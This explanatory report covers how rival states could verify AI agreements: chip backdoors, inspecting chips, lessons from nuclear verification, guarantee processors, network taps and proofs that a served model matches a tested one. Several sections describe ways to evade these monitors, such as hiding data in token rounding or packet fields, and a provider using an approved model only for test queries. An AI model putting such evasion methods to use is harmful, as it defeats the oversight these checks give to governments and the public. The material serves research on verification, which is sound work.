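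The Swiss company Crypto AG deceived governments in this way for decades. Boris Hagelin founded it in 1952 to sell cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. More than 120 governments bought its equipment, partly because the company seemed neutral. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company.

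Deliberate weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines let the CIA and the BND read the diplomatic and military messages of allies, non-aligned states and adversaries. At the operation's peak, the machines accounted for at least 40% of the messages that the US National Security Agency decrypted by machine. They also accounted for about 90% of the BND's diplomatic reporting. A CIA history of the operation, which leaked in 2020, called it the "intelligence coup of the century". The BND sold its share in about 1993, and the CIA remained the owner until about 2018.

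Crypto AG's customers would have learned little from ordinary tests, because the machines did scramble messages and the recipients could unscramble them. Only someone who understood the cipher very well could have seen that a third party could unscramble them too.

Crypto AG's customers transmitted the weakened messages themselves, so the agencies that owned the company only had to listen. A chip that secretly copied model weights would also have to get them out of the data center, and the chip's owner might notice the traffic. A remote shutdown function would be harder to notice, because it might send nothing before its author used it.

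### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China within US export limits. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely. The regulator also asked for supporting documents, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

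The regulator's grounds were indirect. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It added that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. Neither point shows that anyone had found a tracking or remote shutdown function in an H20.

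One Chinese commentator, quoted by Asia Times, went further and wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking. The commentator argued that a backdoor was technically possible because Nvidia's chips have private areas where the data is encrypted. A buyer cannot rule out such a backdoor, but the same reasoning would apply to any chip with an encrypted area.

In its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contain any of these. It argued that secret controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who discovered one could use it. Nvidia does have a strong commercial reason not to install them, but a company with something to hide would publish the same denial. The independent validation that Nvidia also recommends in the post would give a buyer stronger evidence.

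Later that month, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. The story, carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relies on unnamed sources, two with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain who were aware of it. The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the supply chain sources said that in one 2024 case there were also trackers inside Dell servers that contained Nvidia chips.

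Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it knew of no such government program. Super Micro, another server maker, declined to comment on the trackers.

Even if the report is correct, it doesn't support the allegation about the H20. The authorities were tracking shipments that they suspected smugglers would divert to China, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 there openly. A tracker in a box or server is also a separate device, and another source had seen pictures of resellers removing some. Buyers can find a tracker by opening the equipment, but that wouldn't reveal an extra circuit inside a processor. The report is still some evidence that tampering in transit happens.

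Beijing soon began steering buyers away from Nvidia. By mid-August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Customs teams then started looking for both chips at major ports, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

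In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% charge. China responded in January by telling customs officers to block the chip, according to a Reuters report in heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*.

China may have issued the orders for reasons other than the alleged backdoors. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had warned that H200 imports would entrench Nvidia's dominance and slow the country's own chip industry. A government that wanted to protect its chipmakers might have issued the same orders even if it did not believe the allegations.

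Many Chinese buyers still want the chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found over $3 billion in Chinese computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. State-owned engineering groups or ventures with local government backing run some of these projects. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it is a better measure of demand than of chips in use. These buyers apparently doubt the warnings or consider the computing power worth the risk.

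### What a microscope can find

A buyer who has a chip's design can check the chip against it. A chip's logic consists of small standard circuits, called cells, that each perform a simple operation. Technicians can grind and etch away the silicon behind the cells and photograph them with an electron microscope.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works on four chips from different manufacturing generations. Chipmakers label each generation with a size in nanometers, and a lower number means smaller, more tightly packed circuits.

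The team could not alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes in random places in each file, which made the real chip look tampered with. The other researchers then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. The 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

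| Process size | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, and in each, one type of cell had replaced another. Cells added where the design left empty space were easier to find. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, since one speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports that the team expected cleaner rooms, specialized microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

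Checking an AI chip this way would take much more work. The part of the 28-nanometer chip that the team photographed measured just under one square millimeter, while the processor in an H100 covers 814. At the same speed and rate of false alarms per square millimeter, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the processor, and analysts would have about 300,000 suspicious cells to review. The H100's circuits are also much finer than any in the study, so the images would have to be sharper. Better equipment could considerably reduce both the time needed and the number of cells to review.

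The team also photographed only the layer that contains the cells, whereas a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Some alterations described in published research are nearly invisible to microscopes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines this problem in the standard cells from which engineers assemble chips.

Puschner and colleagues assume that the design is free of backdoors and look for changes made during manufacture or transport. This assumption limits the study's relevance to the H20 dispute, because the Chinese regulator suspected Nvidia, which designs the chips. If Nvidia had put a hidden function in the design, the chip would match the design and the microscope would reveal nothing wrong.

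### Checking chips by the thousand

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up scanning. Inspectors could take apart many copies of a chip and expose a different layer in each, so that microscopes could photograph all the layers at once. They could also scan several samples side by side, or use many electron beams on a single layer. Machines that draw the patterns for chip factories already have as many as 260,000 beams. All of these options need more equipment, and taking more copies apart destroys more chips.

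Inspectors who want to trust a chip's attestations could save more time by scanning only the small security module that signs them. They would also have to confirm that the module is properly connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. This shortcut is less useful to a buyer who fears leaks or a remote shutdown, because the circuitry for either could be elsewhere on the chip.

Instead of dismantling finished chips, or in addition to it, inspectors could monitor production to confirm that the factory is using the agreed design. Baker and colleagues consider this technically ambitious too. For most advanced chips, it would also require the consent of TSMC and Taiwan.

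Someone still has to check that the photographed chip matches the design its engineers wrote. Engineers describe a chip in a specialized programming language, and software converts the description into a physical layout. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against that description as an open problem. Repeating the conversion would be a difficult way to check, since it can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design and may not produce the same layout twice.

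Even after a successful match, specialists would have to search the design for functions that shouldn't be there. Baker and colleagues think AI models that read code could help. They also argue that companies might lose less than they fear by disclosing their designs, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. A company that has kept its designs secure would probably find this unpersuasive.

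### What a buyer can do

The buyer's most direct remedy is to take apart a random sample of the delivered chips. If the supplier has altered every chip, one is enough, provided the test can recognize the alteration. If only 1% are altered, the buyer needs to sample 300 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Those 300 chips would cost $9 million at $30,000 each and make up 3% of a shipment of 10,000.

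A government could afford that, but the laboratory work would be harder to arrange. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would need about 1,000 years to photograph 300 processors the size of the H100's. Random testing is therefore realistic only with much faster equipment or a much smaller area to examine. It would also probably miss an alteration made to a few chips intended for one ministry. Nobody can patch a circuit, so a buyer who finds an alteration may have to stop using the whole shipment.

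A buyer can also spread its purchases among several suppliers. If a country buys half of its AI chips from one company and half from another, a remote shutdown by either would stop only half of them. Splitting purchases does less to protect secrets, because either company might be copying the buyer's data. Chips from different brands may also be made in the same TSMC factory.

A buyer could check a small and important task by running the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues propose this for a verifier's own computers. The comparison would expose a false result unless the suppliers had coordinated. Doing this for all of a country's AI work would at least double the number of chips needed.

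Isolating chips from outside networks protects against leaks and remote commands, and doesn't require understanding how the chips work. A military could train a model this way, in a building with no outside connection and guards who check what people carry in and out. A company that serves customers over the internet can't cut itself off completely, but it can restrict and record the data that leaves.

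How well isolation works depends on the size of the secret. At one kilobit per second, the rate in the earlier example, a terabyte of model weights would take centuries to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Isolation also can't stop a function that needs no outside signal, and it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the chips produce false reports for their owner's benefit.

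Isolation can also prevent the seller from checking on the buyer. Location checks that measure signal delay require the chip to answer a distant server. Baker and colleagues also warn that some remote firmware checks may not work with an isolated data center. If the buyer wanted isolation and the seller wanted to prevent resale, they would probably have to agree on visits by inspectors.

### Controls that the buyer knows about

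Governments that want some control over exported chips could require it openly. The Chip Security Act would require location verification, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already confirms the location of some chips. Disclosure would make a secret tracker harder to excuse, since the supplier could have asked for an open one, but it wouldn't prove that the chips have no other functions.

Nvidia favors software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it described the software as optional, installed by customers themselves, and able to read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia says it has since published the code of the part that runs on customers' machines so that outsiders can audit it. Customers can therefore check what that program sends, but they can't use its code to check the processor itself.

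Nvidia opposes hardware kill switches, even for good purposes. In its August 2025 post, the company compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while giving the government a way in. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

The Clipper chip is an odd example to use against secret backdoors, because the government openly announced that it would have access. It shows that a disclosed control can also be insecure. But disclosure gave outside researchers a reason to examine the chip, and Crypto AG's customers had no such warning.

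A supplier can also change the terms of a disclosed control after the sale. Nvidia made its monitoring service compulsory for non-US neoclouds less than a year after describing it as optional, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia had good reason to act against smuggling, but a foreign government might wonder what the company would require next.

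An agreement could limit such changes by specifying which functions the chips may have and who must consent to new ones. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification feature that could also disable chips. Under that rule, a supplier could not lawfully shut down a rival's data center on its own, but the rival would still need evidence that the chips complied with it.

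## How can two rivals rely on the same checking equipment?

A verifier that wants evidence from inside a rival's data center has to rely on equipment in a building the rival controls. The verifier fears that the rival has altered the equipment so that it always reports compliance, while the rival fears that the equipment sends model weights or customers' data to the verifier. Letting either side build the equipment alone would settle that side's fear but make the other's worse.

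Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on the same problem since the late 1980s, and their record gives little reason to hope that two rivals will trust one complicated device.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Most nuclear treaties avoided the problem. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that the United States and Russia counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed an agreed number of warheads to each. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. Measuring the warhead's radiation can confirm this, but it also reveals secret details of the design.

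The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation, analyzes it internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. It might check whether the object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium, or compare the radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, distinguish certification, which satisfies the host that the device leaks nothing, from authentication, which satisfies the inspectors that its result is true. Either is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private. If the inspectors go last, the host can't be sure that they haven't added a transmitter, and if the host goes last, the inspectors can't be sure that the device still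 measures anything.

Russian inspectors faced this problem when they visited the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts didn't let them examine secret weapon components and showed them a green light on a radiation detector instead. One inspector remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

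MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the two sides design the device together and build several copies. The host checks all of them. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. If the host had altered every copy, the inspectors would find the alteration in the one they dismantled, provided they could recognize it. If it had altered one copy out of ten, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of using that one. But both sides have to guard the copies between selection and use, and the procedure could become cumbersome and expensive.

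The United States, Russia, China, and Britain with Norway all worked on information barriers. A US version from 2000 used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that no system had yet satisfied both a host and an inspector at the same time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Neither side can therefore prove to the other that a particular system is free of vulnerabilities, even if it is.

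Programmable electronics are especially hard to check, because looking at a circuit doesn't reveal what its program will do. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz) proposes comparing each stage of development with the one before, from the agreed requirements to the finished device, to confirm that nobody has added a function. Many of the necessary tools are still research projects or don't exist. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead describes testing the working equipment as a whole, by giving it varied challenges and comparing its responses, and reports a trial on a gamma-ray detector. A hidden function that waits for one particular signal could still pass unless the test includes that signal.

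### The case for simple parts

Kütt and Glaser responded to these failures by making the electronics simpler. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 1970s-era 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have mapped the whole 6502 circuit from photographs, and its designers are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. The prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

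*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) avoids digital chips for the sensitive step. In its design, the raw signals pass through only 15 components, and the circuit uses transistors and resistors that anyone can buy. The study leaves open how the two sides would check the detector, cables and power supply around the circuit.

Rivals have accepted simple checking equipment. Inspectors under New START, a US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, could use basic neutron counters. Russia inspected new American equipment for 30 days as part of the approval process, according to Sandia Lab News. These counters mainly confirmed that certain delivery vehicles carried no nuclear material, so they could reveal little secret information.

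The processor in a 1970s Apple computer is too slow to monitor an AI data center. It completes about a million clock cycles per second, while a typical link to the outside carries 12.5 billion bytes (100 gigabits) per second, so the processor would have to handle 12,500 bytes per cycle. Verifying AI therefore takes fast, complicated electronics somewhere, and the proposals differ mainly in who has to trust those electronics.

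### Security built into the AI chip

The simplest arrangement adds no equipment. The AI chip provides the attestation, and it is well placed to do so because it performs the computation. But both sides have to trust the chip's designer, factory and firmware, and whoever manages the keys. Inspectors also can't yet rule out that a supplier has altered a processor of this size.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give further reasons to doubt the security of commercial chips. Chipmakers usually plan for attackers weaker than a hostile government and rush to release each new product, which leaves less time for security testing. Buyers are poorly equipped to notice the resulting weaknesses.

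Better oversight of manufacturing could help. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing protections and finds none sufficient alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and giving neutral third parties a role in verification. The United States and China would first have to agree on which parties are neutral.

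### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Aarne and Petrie propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which consists of a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor produces claims about the chip that outsiders can verify, for example that the chip wasn't used in a large training run last month or that it won't be used in one without approval. Both sides then need to trust this smaller processor and its enclosure, rather than everything in the AI chip.

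The two rivals could start from an existing design, such as the open-source security chip OpenTitan, and have experts from many countries review it. Reviewers might still miss a weakness that the designers had carefully hidden. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. Creating a new design jointly would make this harder, because engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice to each other.

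If the two sides can't work together even to that extent, each could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could not get forbidden work approved, because the other would block it. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that overhead rises from 5% to 10%, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip. They think the idea could still be viable despite this increase.

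The mechanism that compares the two outputs still needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each side making one. They consider enclosures harder to verify than processors, because the science of physical protection is less mature than cryptography and engineers can't prove that an enclosure is correct, as they can with some software.

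FlexHEG also needs supporting institutions. Inspectors would have to oversee production, a registry would have to track the chips, and governments would need separate controls for chips without a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body could quickly set an interim standard using existing technology, but that high assurance would take longer.

### Separate devices and a shared view

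In Naci Cankaya's designs, each side trusts only its own devices, and both sides watch what passes between the devices. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to the network taps. The owner can check the hashes by recalculating them from its split copy of the signal, but the verifier's device could still hide a message in the pauses between hashes. The owner's relay therefore sends the hashes on with new timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the relay hasn't changed the hashes.

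The shared parts are the fibers, the splitters and the one-way optical links. The simplest splitters are made only of fused glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If examining a part would destroy it, inspectors could swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

Some steps need random numbers that neither side controls. Network packets contain fields that are supposed to be unpredictable, and the owner could use them to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these fields with a device on the link called an active warden, but whoever chose the new values could also hide a message in them. The two sides therefore choose the values together. To generate one digit, for example, the owner's device might pick 7 and the verifier's 5, with each committing to its choice before either reveals it. They add the two and keep the last digit of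 the sum, 2. Neither side can steer the result because each must choose without knowing the other's digit.

The closed room that reruns samples of the work follows the same principle. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends adding a third party's computers to those of the owner and the verifier. Small devices would control what may leave the room. TrustGuard, an earlier research prototype of such a device, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct.

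This approach assumes that each side can trust its own equipment. Cankaya would treat any chip as untrustworthy unless the side relying on it had made it domestically, so a country without chip factories would have to depend on an ally. The sets of computers also must not share a flaw, or one attack could defeat them all. A device can also be rigged to leak information by failing. If the verifier's computers are rigged to disagree with the owner's, no verdict leaves the room, but the verifier learns one bit of information from its absence. Cankaya would set a limit on such faults and investigate any device that exceeded it.

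The tap also can't stop information that the owner hides in a model's ordinary answers. Even if the verifier reruns the work, small rounding differences leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a terabyte of weights in under three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day. The design therefore depends on making reruns match exactly.

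| | Security in the AI chip | Guarantee processor | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What both sides must trust** | The chip's designer, factory, firmware and keys | The enclosure, and a processor that they have reviewed, designed together or duplicated | Fibers, splitters, one-way links and the guarding of the building |
| **Chips already in use** | Covered only if they have the feature | Need separate controls if they lack the processor | Covered, in principle |
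| **Progress so far** | On sale, but built for commercial threats | Some security components exist | Some parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole |

The nuclear experience favors separate devices, because both sides have to inspect only the shared parts, which are very simple. But that experience is with small instruments that inspectors use on one object at a time. Nobody has run a system like Cankaya's in a busy data center for even a day.

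### When a monitor can also switch chips off

A FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, a chip might run only with a valid operating license. A government that could withhold the license could threaten to shut down a rival's data centers, so a state might reject the equipment even if it intended to obey every rule.

Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one side build the guarantee processor for the other's chips, since a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism might let the builder restrict those chips. They are more open to each side building the enclosures for the other's chips. Each side would want to make the enclosures hard to open, and a builder with no access to the chips could do less harm.

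Giving each device one processor from each side stops either side from approving forbidden work alone, but it could also let either side block permitted work. A backdoor that made one processor give wrong answers on command would create a mismatch, and the device would lock.

Aarne and Petrie's proposed guardrails center on who may change the rules that the processors enforce. Changing them could require the consent of every designated approver or of a large majority. If the approvers were the United States, China and the European Union, and all had to agree, the United States couldn't order a shutdown of Chinese chips because China could refuse. But China could also block a penalty it deserved. Requiring only a two-thirds majority would prevent this, but the other two could then outvote China when it had done nothing wrong. States that fear coercion more than cheating will probably insist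 on a veto.

Rule updates could also expire, so that no device keeps running on old rules indefinitely. But a party could then refuse to renew the rules and wait for them to lapse. Aarne and Petrie would have the chips fall back on a baseline set of rules, which would also serve as a bill of rights. Refusing to renew achieves little if the baseline permits ordinary work, but it amounts to an off switch if the baseline stops the chips. All these guardrails work only if the guarantee processor applies them correctly.

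Network taps give the verifier less power. A splitter only copies light, and a disagreement in the closed room holds back a report without stopping any AI work. The active warden is riskier for the owner. It receives and re-sends every packet, so the data center would lose its connection if the warden stopped. The two sides would have to agree on who may repair or restart it and what the data center may do while it is down.

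### Cost, delay and guards

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of protecting a large data center, where guards and inspections could cost more than the electronics.

Speed is another concern. The authors' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one large link carries 100,000. They reply that other researchers have built an active warden that keeps up with such a link, and that Google handles 37,000 megabits per second on one ordinary server. Their device would also delay traffic by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to hide timing signals. A chatbot's user would hardly notice, but training would slow down badly if every message between chips waited that long. Cankaya would therefore keep wardens off the links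 between chips.

One reader asked whether the system would rule out training a model across several data centers, because nobody could guard the cables between them. Cankaya called this a tricky case and suggested sampling traffic on the cables at random, so that the owner could not predict which one the verifier would check. He doubts this will be an immediate obstacle, since the largest new data centers will probably be big enough to train a model on their own.

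Guarding the building is the most serious practical difficulty. The owner could bypass the taps by sending information out by radio, through the power lines or even as heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others. Cankaya's separate draft proposes sensors for stray signals that would send the verifier only an alarm, along with radio jamming and power-line filters to suppress leaks. Suitable filters exist, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, mostly by hand. The draft also proposes inspection teams of people from different backgrounds, who would watch one another as well as the equipment.

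The closed room needs even tighter security, because the verifier's computers there handle the owner's secrets directly and a leak of a few bits could matter. It might hold only three racks, which would be easier to guard than a whole data center. Having one room per site would keep the secrets on site but give guards more rooms to protect. A room shared by several sites would mean fewer rooms to guard, but the owner would have to send its secrets there.

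Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful that states would accept such intrusions. States have let foreign inspectors and instruments near sensitive nuclear sites, and the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Those systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But Baker's argument assumes that engineers first develop secure and private ways to inspect AI hardware, and the nuclear laboratories never managed the equivalent for complicated electronics.

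Some researchers in both fields are trying to keep the secret from the checking device entirely. Yan and Glaser describe a warhead test in which the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. If the warhead is genuine, its image and the negative cancel out, and the inspector sees a blank result that reveals nothing about the design.

For AI, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, slightly more than the 10,000 daily replays in the earlier example of a 200,000-GPU fleet. Each proof would probably take about ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger. Standard versions also require the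 owner to publish the model's architecture, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding. Even with such proofs, the verifier would need the taps, and guards around the building, to know that the chips had done nothing else.

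## What has to be checked when a model is released or withheld?

A company could comply with every limit on chips and training and still release a model it had promised to test first, or keep using one it had promised to shelve. Promises about finished models take four main forms, and each needs its own evidence.

| Promise | Evidence that the developer kept it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
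| To test a model before release | A dated record of the tests, the results and the exact model tested | The tests were too easy, or customers get another model |
| To release only an approved model | A match between the approved model and the one in use | The developer changes the model later |
| To publish a model in full | Files that run, match the tested ones and include everything on an agreed list | The developer has kept a stronger version |
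| Not to release or use a model | No public download or service, and an account of what the developer's chips are running | Secret copies, or chips that the verifier doesn't know about |

### Testing before release

Under the voluntary US scheme of June 2026, developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The government knows that it received a model and ran tests, but everyone else depends on its report. To be useful to others, the report would have to name the tests, give the results and dates, and identify the model precisely enough to allow it to be compared later.

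Independent evaluators often lack the access to write such a report. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. Developers also keep their weights secret, and evaluators do the same with their test questions, which may include classified material. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed ways to run an audit without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

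South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed a way to publish test results that outsiders can check without seeing the model's weights. The developer runs a model with fixed, secret weights on a set of questions, then publishes the score with a cryptographic proof that those weights achieved it. The proof would stop a developer from inventing a result, but it wouldn't show that the test measured the right danger or that the developer hadn't trained the model on the same questions.

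A developer that tests a model, finds it dangerous and releases it anyway has still kept a promise to test. Governments that want more than testing need a promise to release only models that a named body has approved.

### Is the published file the one that passed?

For an open-weight release, a hash commitment is almost enough to establish whether the released model is the one that was tested. The tester computes a hash of the weights at the start of the tests and gives it to the other parties. After the release, anyone can download the weights, compute their hash and check that it matches. Hashing a terabyte of weights at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

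Before today's large models, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed in *AI Verification* that inspectors of military systems such as drones keep a hash of the software they examined and use it later to check whether anyone had changed it.

A released model's hash can differ from the tested model's hash without any deception. Developers often publish a model in several versions, some with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller computers. Each version has its own hash even if they all behave almost alike, so an agreement has to state which versions the testers approved.

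A hash also covers only the files used to compute it. To run a model, users also need settings, some code and the model's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. Changing any of these can alter the model's answers. A promise to publish a model "in full" should therefore come with a list of files and a hash for each.

If all the hashes match, the public has received exactly what the testers examined, including any backdoor they missed. The developer may still have kept a better model for itself.

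### Which model is answering?

Most customers of the leading AI companies receive a model's answers but not the model file. A company could therefore show them the correct hash of the approved model while using a different model to produce the answers.

A provider might save money by not running a model as advertised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely than advertised and giving the model less time to reason. If the provider does this for only a small share of requests, customers can't detect it from the output text alone.

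A checker with a trusted copy of the approved model can test more reliably whether a service is running that model. It sends the same questions to the service and to its own copy, with both set to choose the most likely word at every step, and counts how often the answers agree. Even if the service is running the approved model, the answers won't always agree, because different computers round numbers differently. The checker therefore first has to measure how often two machines known to be running the same model agree.

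Suppose an honest service matches the copy on 95% of questions, and a cheaper model matches it on 80%. Out of 400 questions, the honest service should match on about 380 and the cheaper model on about 320, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But if the provider sends only 5% of requests to the cheaper model, the expected number of matches falls only to 377, a drop that chance could easily produce. The checker would need about 10,000 questions to detect this substitution 95% of the time while wrongly accusing 5% of honest providers.

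Anyone can already make such spot checks on a company that serves an open-weight model, as *DiFR* (2025) shows in a small case study of companies that serve Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider supplies both the text and a compact fingerprint of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer. The checker compares the fingerprint with its own calculation.

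Both methods are much less useful for closed models. As Song observes, a customer of a closed service has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions that the company gives the model. A government tester might have both. Testers without the weights can repeat some of their own questions after the release, but this would reveal only fairly large changes. The provider must also be unable to tell test questions from ordinary ones, because otherwise it could use the approved model for the tests and a different one for everyone else.

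### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a prototype called FlashProve, which its researchers built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, and each proof links an answer to that commitment. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

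The proofs could show that a released model is the one that was tested. An evaluator would ask for proofs along with the answers to its test questions and note which cryptographic commitment they refer to. If a customer's proof later refers to the same commitment, the customer is using the model that the evaluator tested. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that without something like this, an evaluator can't confirm that the tested and released models are the same.

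Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec gives these figures:

| Step | Time or size |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
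| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. According to Song, the baseline is prefill, the step in which a model reads a text all at once. The overhead is high but much lower than that of earlier systems. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

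Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, so no large company is likely to prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample that the verifier chose afterwards. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the GPU time, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%.

The limit of 16 million requests per commitment is another reason to prove only a sample of requests. For a fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day, one commitment would last more than four years at 10,000 proofs a day, but about 80 seconds if the company proved every request.

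A FlashProve proof also covers less than a customer might assume. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Chatbots usually choose among the likely tokens partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes, but it covers only the shortened reply.

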